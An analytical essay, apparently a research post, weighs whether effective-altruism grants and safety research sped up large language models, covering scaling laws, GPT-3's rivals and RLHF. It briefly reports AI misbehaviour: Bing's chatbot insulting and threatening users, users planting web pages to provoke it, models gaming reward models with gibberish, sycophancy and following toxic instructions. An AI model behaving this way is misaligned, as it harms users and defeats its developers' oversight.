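Later assessments of the grant have focused mainly on the board seat. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he does not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He conceded that OpenAI had contributed to hype and faster progress, which leaves less time to prepare, but thought it had also set good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that might have taken its place. He judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. He was judging his own work, since he had held the board seat. By then he was also married to Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

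Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, went further in 2023 and called the grant "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened without it. He thought $30 million was cheap for the influence it bought, and that the grant had led OpenAI to put more emphasis on alignment. He thought the money had only a tiny effect on the speed of AI, and worried more that the grant had acted as an endorsement and drawn effective altruists into jobs at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy funds Redwood, which gives him some reason to think well of its judgement. His verdict also depends on the money having been easy to replace and the board seat hard to replace, since another donor might not have asked for any say over safety.

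Outsiders can't easily check how much the board seat achieved. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but he wasn't sure how much he could legally share. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Critics of the grant took this as proof that it had bought little control. One defender answered that forecasters had thought Altman might well stay out, and that if he had, the same critics would now be calling the seat a success.

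## Would someone else have built large language models?

If OpenAI had closed in 2018, or dropped its language work to save money, another company would have had to be both able and willing to build LLMs. Google had the researchers, computers and money to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published it. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, said the company "clearly had the resources", but Turc wasn't sure Google would have made such a model a priority. Most of the disagreement about what would have happened without OpenAI is about whether other companies would have been willing to build LLMs.

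### The steps to GPT-3

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 and nearly all later LLMs use. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so each step depended on the one before. A transformer uses a technique called attention to compare all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits graphics processors because they do many calculations in parallel. The researchers wanted to improve machine translation, and Google paid for the work. Attention came from academic research on translation in 2014. Facebook was close behind Google, or arguably level with it. In May 2017 its researchers published a different translation network that also processed words in parallel.

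The next step was generative pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict the next word before adapting it to a task with a small set of examples. Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI did this with a transformer and published the first GPT in June 2018. OpenAI's donors, including Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. *List of large language models* gives the computing used for training as one petaflop/s-day, or a million billion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

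Several groups were within months of the same idea. Two Google researchers had pretrained smaller networks on next-word prediction in 2015. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder did so with an older type of network in January 2018, and the Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen funded, followed in February with a model called ELMo. Also in January, a team at Google trained a transformer of the same kind as GPT to write articles in the style of Wikipedia. Radford's contribution was to combine this pretraining with a transformer. Someone else would probably have done so within a year or two.

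After that, developers mostly made the models bigger. The table gives their size in parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.

| Date | Model | Who built it and paid | Parameters, billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI, from donations | 0.117 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI, from donations | 1.5 |
| September 2019 | Megatron | Nvidia | 8.3 |
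| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI, after Microsoft's investment | 175 |

Google, Nvidia and Microsoft didn't need charitable money to build language models, and by early 2020 each had built one larger than GPT-2. Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's Turing-NLG were built to continue a text, as GPT-3 was. But Google trained BERT to fill in missing words, which is useful for search but not for writing, and T5 to turn one text into another, such as an article into a summary.

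Over the longer run, too, most of the ideas came from industry. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared companies by their publications, training runs and technical innovations, and found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the innovations behind LLMs. Of the three, only OpenAI ever relied on donations.

OpenAI did take the biggest step in the table, from 17 billion parameters to 175 billion, and in May 2020 nobody else had announced a model close to that size.

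### Scaling laws

Scaling laws made that step easier to justify. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. A lab can train a series of small models and use the formula to forecast how good a large one will be before paying for it.

OpenAI's version came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each model they measured the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. As long as data and computing power weren't holding the model back, the loss *L* fell with the number of parameters *N* according to

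*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *N*c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so it falls by about 5 per cent. For data the exponent was 0.095. For computing power it was 0.050, which means that ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Each gain is small, but the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of computing power, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A lab that believed this could buy progress without waiting for a clever new idea. OpenAI relied on the same method for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted some aspects of that model's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

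Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published a similar law more than two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition and trained them on larger and larger slices of data, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas the error followed

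error = α*m*^β

where *m* is the amount of training data and β is negative. For models that predict the next word, β was about −0.066, so twice the data cut the loss by 4 to 5 per cent. Two quite different network designs gave almost exactly the same exponent. The team concluded that simply enlarging models and datasets was likely to improve accuracy predictably, and suggested that developers use the curves to plan their spending on computers. Baidu paid for all this, and anyone could read it six months before the first GPT came out.

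Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI called the Baidu study perhaps the closest to their own. They used transformers, while Baidu had used older networks, and they also worked out how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. The most important difference was in the two teams' estimates of how much data a larger model needs. In the Baidu experiments the best model size grew as *m*^0.69, where *m* is the amount of data, so a model eight times larger went with about 20 times as much data (8^(1/0.69) ≈ 20). OpenAI found that roughly five times as much was enough to avoid losing performance (8^0.74 ≈ 5). The two teams weren't measuring exactly the same thing, but OpenAI's figure made very large models look far more practical, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

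In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so the earlier advice had put too much weight on model size. By their formula, a model as good as GPT-3 needed only a third of the computing power. OpenAI had therefore taken its boldest step, GPT-3, partly on mistaken advice, though the broader claim that scaling up improves models was right.

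The scaling law was close to a simultaneous discovery. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published similar predictions in 2019, about when Kaplan and colleagues were finishing their work. However, the Baidu and OpenAI groups shared a member, Dario Amodei. At Baidu he led a speech recognition paper, cited by Hestness and colleagues, in which errors also fell as a power of the amount of data. He then moved to OpenAI, where he guided the 2020 study. Baidu, not an EA donor, paid him during the earlier work.

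Open Philanthropy did pay for some research on scaling laws. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) acknowledges Open Philanthropy's partial support for two of its authors, Jared Kaplan, who had co-led the OpenAI study, and Utkarsh Sharma. But the paper offers a theory of why the laws hold, and it came out nine months after GPT-3.

Baidu's example also counts against the idea that LLMs were inevitable. The company knew the scaling law in 2017 and had plenty of money, but it didn't announce a model of GPT-3's size, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, until December 2021.

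### How quickly did others catch up?

Ben Cottier investigated this question in 2022 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. He defined a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text from left to right, uses all of its parameters for every word, and took at least 10²³ calculations to train (GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³). He searched a database of AI models, asked around for others and found 13 that qualified. He then studied nine models closely, including GPT-3 and two that fell short of it. The project took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

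| Model | Developer | Date | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | trained by December 2020 | better |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | April 2021 | worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | uncertain |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | October 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | December 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
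| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | about equal |

DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was the first developer to deliberately and successfully copy GPT-3 and share the result with outside researchers, 23 months after GPT-3 was published. Meta's model, OPT-175B, was about 2 per cent less accurate on the tests used for both models.

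A capable rival didn't need the full 23 months. Most rivals weren't trying to copy GPT-3, and several had built something comparable long before Meta did. Meta's project took only 78 days, and Naver, which had bought a supercomputer by October 2020, could have started training then.

Cost kept most other organisations out. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million with the preliminary experiments, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Lack of expertise was the next biggest obstacle. He was 85 per cent confident that only AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or governments, had developed such models in the two years after GPT-3. A university could have produced the first GPT, but probably not GPT-3.

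DeepMind and Google had the money and expertise to build large language models, but Rethink Priorities concluded that they did not appreciate how useful the models would be or how predictably they would improve with scale. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work on large language models by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

He also gave the same numbers for what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws. He thought another developer would have found the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 about six months later. He took this as a sign that independent discovery had played little part in how such models spread, though it also suggests that independent discovery wasn't far off. He warned that many of his conclusions rested on intuition and a handful of cases.

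### What were the rivals doing before May 2020?

Every model in the second table came from developers who already knew that GPT-3 worked. DeepMind's researchers wrote that OpenAI's work had inspired Gopher. These developers followed quickly, which is good evidence that they were able to build large language models but poor evidence of whether they would have done so without OpenAI's example.

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the one secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, because scientists who know that a problem has an answer are halfway to finding it. Gwern argued that Google and DeepMind had the people, hardware and budgets for GPT-3 but did not share the belief in scale held by OpenAI's leaders. DeepMind had already used about half as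 much computing power as GPT-3 required to train AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo. Five months after GPT-3 came out, nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters.

That silence was misleading, because DeepMind began training Gopher the next month and kept it quiet for a year. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on the project, told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google was also spending heavily. In January 2020 it published Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters that had taken about a third as much computing power to train as GPT-3.

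Irving's account is the best evidence that a rival was already on the way. But he had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, and he wanted large language models for research on alignment. If the safety movement had never existed, he might not have been at DeepMind or wanted such a model. This is an example of Ngo's point that the likely substitutes sometimes came from the same movement. Irving's tie to the movement matters less if only the EA money is missing, since Google owned DeepMind and paid for Gopher.

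Cottier also tried to work out when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 if they had looked only at what came before it. He made three estimates. The average trend in training computation would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months late. The most expensive models usually run well ahead of the average, and allowing for that gave July 2020, two months late. A researcher with experience of training large models thought that GPT-3 had moved other labs forward by about a year. He gave the three estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

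0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

His 90 per cent interval was 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, and the trend includes OpenAI's own earlier models.

That last problem affects nearly all the evidence from 2018 onwards. Google's researchers made one version of BERT the same size as the first GPT for comparison, and Nvidia based Megatron largely on GPT-2. Such work predates GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, but it was not independent of OpenAI. To find work that owed nothing to OpenAI's language models, we have to go back to before June 2018, to the transformer, the early experiments with pretraining and the Baidu study. By then other people had found all the main ingredients, but nobody had shown what would happen if a company spent millions of dollars combining them.

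### Do inventions depend on their inventors?

Many inventions have had several inventors. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and the demand exist. Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He had studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber, and he argued that discoveries with only one discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. Many turn out to have had forgotten predecessors. Others would have had a second discoverer, but researchers usually drop a project when they learn somebody has beaten them to it.

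Such lists can include discoveries that two people made, but not the ones that nobody made because the right person never came along. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated how much this could hide by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three people in 61. Merton's list was similar, with 179 pairs and 51 triples. Yet 368 of Price's apples have only one taker and another 368 have none. A list like Merton's could therefore arise even if more than half of the discoveries that were made depended on a single person.

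Unlike the blindfolded people in Price's model, researchers can see which problems look promising, and they can try again the next year. The model is still a reason not to treat a long list of simultaneous inventions as proof that everything gets invented on time.

Pretraining had several discoverers within a few months, and three groups found the scaling law within about two years. The transformer may have had only one source, but there were other ways to process words in parallel, and Gwern thinks that even the older networks would probably have worked at a higher cost. The jump to GPT-3's scale is the best candidate for a step that only one group would have taken. But it was mainly a decision to spend money, and DeepMind was moving towards the same decision.

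### Could scaling have gone unnoticed for years?

David Manheim thinks people accept the "someone else would have done it" argument too easily. In his invented history, nobody prominent worries about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Transformers still come out of research on translation. By 2021 cloud companies are selling models slightly better than GPT-2 as dull business software, but nobody sees them as a step towards general intelligence, so nobody makes them much bigger. Hobbyists eventually notice that scale helps, and the big companies take up the idea. Developers don't reach the computing power behind GPT-3.5, the model on which OpenAI based the first ChatGPT, until about 2025.

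Even the leading sceptic of the view that LLMs were inevitable thinks they would exist by now without EA, having arrived about three years later than they did. His estimate also assumes the absence of far more than EA money, including DeepMind, which was founded before effective altruism got its name.

One reader thought the delay would have been much shorter. Moore's law was famous, computer scientists were already predicting when machines would match people, and thinking machines were a common subject in philosophy classes and science fiction. Many people were pursuing the same opportunities, so a different combination of founders and investors would have done something similar, perhaps a little later or a little less well. The reader guessed that without Yudkowsky and other early writers on AI risk, AI development would have been six months to a year behind by 2025.

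Manheim replied that people who argue this way "seem to assume nothing could really be different". He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with their goals and incentives, would have focused on LLMs if they had led the field. He also pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades from the 1970s, as did nuclear power, because there was too little excitement or demand in the market.

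These examples show that a technology can exist for a long time before people invest in it. But solar panels were expensive and had to compete with cheap fossil fuels, while nuclear plants faced enormous costs and public opposition. Language models had a commercial use almost immediately. Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, a year after publishing it, and had good reason to keep improving it. Manheim could fairly answer that better search doesn't require a model that writes. Companies might have spent years on small, specialised models that made money, as they do in his story.

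The history of neural networks supports him better than the history of solar power does. Researchers had known about neural networks for decades, but most of the field ignored them. In 2010, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, everyone who believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. The neglect ended in 2012, when a graduate student used two gaming graphics cards to train a network that won a major image recognition contest. By then, one believer with a computer costing perhaps $1,500 could prove everyone else wrong. Doing the same for large language models in 2020 took a company willing to risk about $12 million on a single training run, though more companies could have afforded to try as hardware got cheaper.

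## Did safety research supply the techniques that made language models useful?

GPT-3 was powerful but awkward to use because OpenAI had trained it to continue text, not to follow requests. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. ChatGPT, released two and a half years later, usually did what people asked. Part of the difference came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which people worried about the risks of AI had developed as safety research. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj described Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei as early effective altruists who had co-invented RLHF, and wrote that it "turned out to be essential for building the dangerous thing". No other safety research has a stronger claim to have helped create LLM products.

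### How RLHF works

OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of this process.

About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts (the requests that users type), and the researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would have been enough by itself.

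Next came comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second network that gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) to an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. For each pair the loss was

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*w) − *r*(*x*, *y*l))

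where *y*w is the preferred answer, *y*l is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 88 per cent, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12 per cent and the loss is 2.13. Training makes the average loss as small as possible. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

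In the last step, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. The quantity to maximise was

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model now gives the answer, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier probabilities. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answers that people compared. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well.

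Perfect training would make each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β). With β = 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4. RLHF therefore mostly makes a model favour good answers it could already have given. This helps explain why RLHF is cheap and why it could not have produced ChatGPT without a strong language model to start from.

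### From backflips to InstructGPT

Researchers first used RLHF to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, a skill that is hard to define with a scoring rule. The researchers' motive was safety. Engineers often can't specify exactly what they want, and a powerful system that pursued a badly specified goal could do great harm.

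Academics had been training systems on people's ratings and rankings for years. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as one that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012. The formula that links scores to preferences dates from 1952. The contribution of Christiano's group was to make the approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

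Christiano wanted to apply it to language straight away. In mid-2017 he tried a prototype with Alec Radford, who later built the first GPT, but they used an older type of network and the results were unpromising. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time people preferred its continuations to the untuned model's.

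The model did less well at summarizing. After 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Judges preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, perhaps because copying makes a summary more likely to be accurate and easier to check. The researchers took this as a sign that the judgments didn't really measure the quality they cared about.

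Other researchers were also working on this. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human evaluations at about the same time, and Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had used human ratings to improve translation in 2018. The penalty for drifting came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had applied reinforcement learning to music and then to dialogue.

By 2022 the method was ready for products. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 was given a prompt to help it follow instructions. The reinforcement learning run for the larger InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the amount used to train GPT-3.

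InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. But mainly it followed instructions better, including harmful ones. When the researchers told it to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, so the method improved the product more clearly than it reduced the danger.

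### Who paid for it?

OpenAI and DeepMind employed the people who did this research.

| Paper | Date | Authors' employers during the work | Main sources of OpenAI's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | donors, including Open Philanthropy |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | OpenAI | donors, then also Microsoft |
| Ouyang and colleagues | March 2022 | OpenAI | investors, chiefly Microsoft |

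The 2017 paper acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and mentions no grant. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had begun only three months earlier, so a little of it may have gone towards OpenAI's share of the work. But the experiments cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one of their Atari runs cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. The main expense was salaries, and Google's DeepMind employed three of the six authors.

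RLHF is therefore good evidence that people with safety motives influenced LLM products, but weak evidence that grants did. The grant might still have helped indirectly, because OpenAI might have kept a smaller safety team without it. None of these papers can show how large any such effect on OpenAI's priorities was.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, that the choice between them made little difference to AI companies' income at the time, and that others would certainly have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He thought developing RLHF early was still worthwhile because researchers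 could then find out where it fails and work on harder problems.

Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He called RLHF "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought in billions in extra investment. He also denied that anyone else had been about to do the same, saying that the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that had built an RLHF system was Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

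Habryka's "only difference" is an overstatement, because OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which it based ChatGPT. But Christiano's "nearly as well" also looks too strong. A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only by imitation 73 per cent of the time. We can roughly divide the credit using the formula behind the reward model. InstructGPT's 85 per cent preference rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.7 points, since ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.7, and its 73 per cent rate over the imitation model to a gap of 1.0. Imitation would then account for the remaining 0.7 points, or about two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3.

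Even so, imitation achieved a good deal, and OpenAI had used only 13,000 prompts for it. A company without RLHF could have paid for many more demonstrations. In 2021 Google's FLAN project and a separate effort called T0 were already teaching models to follow instructions in another way, by rewriting existing language tasks as instructions and training models on them. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the same two collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 or 79 per cent of the time. Without RLHF, then, models could still have followed instructions, though at first noticeably less well, which contradicts henryaj's claim that such models would "just parrot back plausible words".

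Much of the argument was about two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised training on human demonstrations and on the model outputs that people had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it used a reward model and reinforcement learning. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that the two models may also have differed in their training data or in other ways. OpenAI had already used people's ratings to train the older model, so the comparison tests the reinforcement learning step, not human feedback as a whole.

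Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. It probably reached 100 million monthly users within two months. The history of InstructGPT partly supports him. OpenAI was already supplying developers with models tuned on human feedback in early 2022, and these caused far less excitement. But a free chat window helps only if the model is worth talking to. One commenter who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found its conversation unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

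Habryka saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as a natural experiment. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that supervised training produced a chatbot that was "economically unviable", and that RLHF had therefore mattered a lot.

This is weak evidence, because the premise was a guess and Bing's chatbot differed from ChatGPT in other ways. For instance, it could search the web, so users could plant pages there to provoke it. Another commenter noticed that it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, two models trained without RLHF, did not, which suggests Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Still, Habryka had identified a problem that average test scores can miss. A company that puts a chatbot in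 front of millions of people needs to prevent its worst answers, and a reward model lets it penalise them.

Christiano thought someone else would have developed RLHF, and gave the example of John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety. He wanted an example from a company that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot tuned with RLHF, in September 2022, but it doesn't meet Habryka's condition because Irving was a senior author of the paper.

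The academic work is better evidence that these techniques could have developed without safety research. By 2019 other groups had trained language systems on human judgements, and the penalty term already existed. None of those groups had tuned a model close to the size of GPT-3, but companies trying to sell such models would have had a strong reason to try, and the method was cheap. Without OpenAI's safety team, chatbots would most likely have been worse for a while, until RLHF or a cruder substitute arrived.

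Another commenter objected that if RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work can't have done much good for safety either. Christiano replied that when and how people do something matters, even if it was bound to happen. That is a fair answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because any useful head start the early work gave safety researchers also went to the people building products.

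### RLHF after ChatGPT

RLHF is now one stage in a longer process. Since late 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it described combining the two. It used automatic checks to reward correct answers in maths and programming, and reward models fitted to preferences to make R1 helpful and harmless.

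In 2026 developers still need preference comparisons to train qualities that no program can check, such as tone or when to refuse a request, though another AI model often makes the comparisons. Recent progress in maths and programming depends much less on human preferences. It may still have benefited from the early RLHF work, which showed how to run reinforcement learning on a large language model without ruining it. The basic procedure is similar, but an automatic checker replaces the reward model.

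### Did researchers scale up language models for the sake of safety?

Christiano thinks people who blame RLHF are criticizing the wrong work. He thinks the best argument that safety-minded researchers did harm is that they helped train large language models in the first place.

Some of the OpenAI researchers who worked on language models had safety reasons for doing so. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning rewards for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks" (RL is reinforcement learning), because people express complicated values in words. Five of the eight authors, including Amodei and Tom Brown, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper the following year. Christiano recalls that he and Irving both saw language models as the most important setting for alignment research. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure to scale up language models while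 others at OpenAI were working on GPT-2.

Their research plans also required bigger models. Irving wanted to move on from RLHF to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. Christiano expected methods like this to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He finds this the most convincing argument against the value of his early work, because researchers could have waited for others to build the larger models.

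These are first-hand accounts, and the 2019 paper is especially useful because its authors wrote it before anyone blamed them for ChatGPT. But they explain why certain researchers wanted language models, not why OpenAI spent millions on them. Radford had started the GPT series for reasons unrelated to alignment. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer, according to the journalist Karen Hao, whom henryaj quotes. In henryaj's summary of Hao, Amodei saw scaling language models as the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Many colleagues were sceptical, but other leaders at OpenAI backed him.

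Amodei probably wanted both powerful AI and safety research, and his safety motives may well have made him push harder for GPT-3. We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have waited without him, since its other leaders also believed in scaling up models. People from the safety world were pushing for GPT-3, but Microsoft supplied the computer used to train it.

### Does safety research usually make AI more capable?

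RLHF could be an unusual case. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined more generally how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow their general ability. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. Then they calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

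| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
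| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first five safety benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test is. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF. If people prefer cleverer answers, training a model to match their preferences will tend to reward cleverness along with good behaviour.

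Later studies have found weaker links, though they used different tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to use dangerous tools when acting as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10 per cent on the scale above) between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. After adjusting for the models' knowledge, it found no link between any of the three most widely applied safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks, though with so few models it could have missed a weak one. It measured knowledge with GPQA, a test designed partly for safety research.

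The 2026 audit found that three of the newer safety tests ranked the same 18 models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually produced similar rankings, while tests of the same safety concept often did not. So a benchmark that has a low correlation with capability may measure a separate kind of safety, or it may not measure anything very consistently.

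None of these studies shows that safety research made AI more capable. They compare finished models, and the correlations in the table are most likely high because larger and better-trained models do well on nearly everything. But the results matter for judging grants, because a research team that measures its success by a test that tracks capability can improve its results simply by making models more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that this has happened in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. They describe the field as popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Some EA safety money may therefore have paid for ordinary improvements to AI, but Ren and colleagues don't estimate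 how much.

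## Did people and ideas matter more than money?

AI companies paid for most of the work on RLHF, but people who feared powerful AI did much of it. If the safety movement made LLMs arrive sooner, it may have done so less through grants than through people like these and the ideas and introductions that helped start the companies that hired them.

### How DeepMind found its first investor

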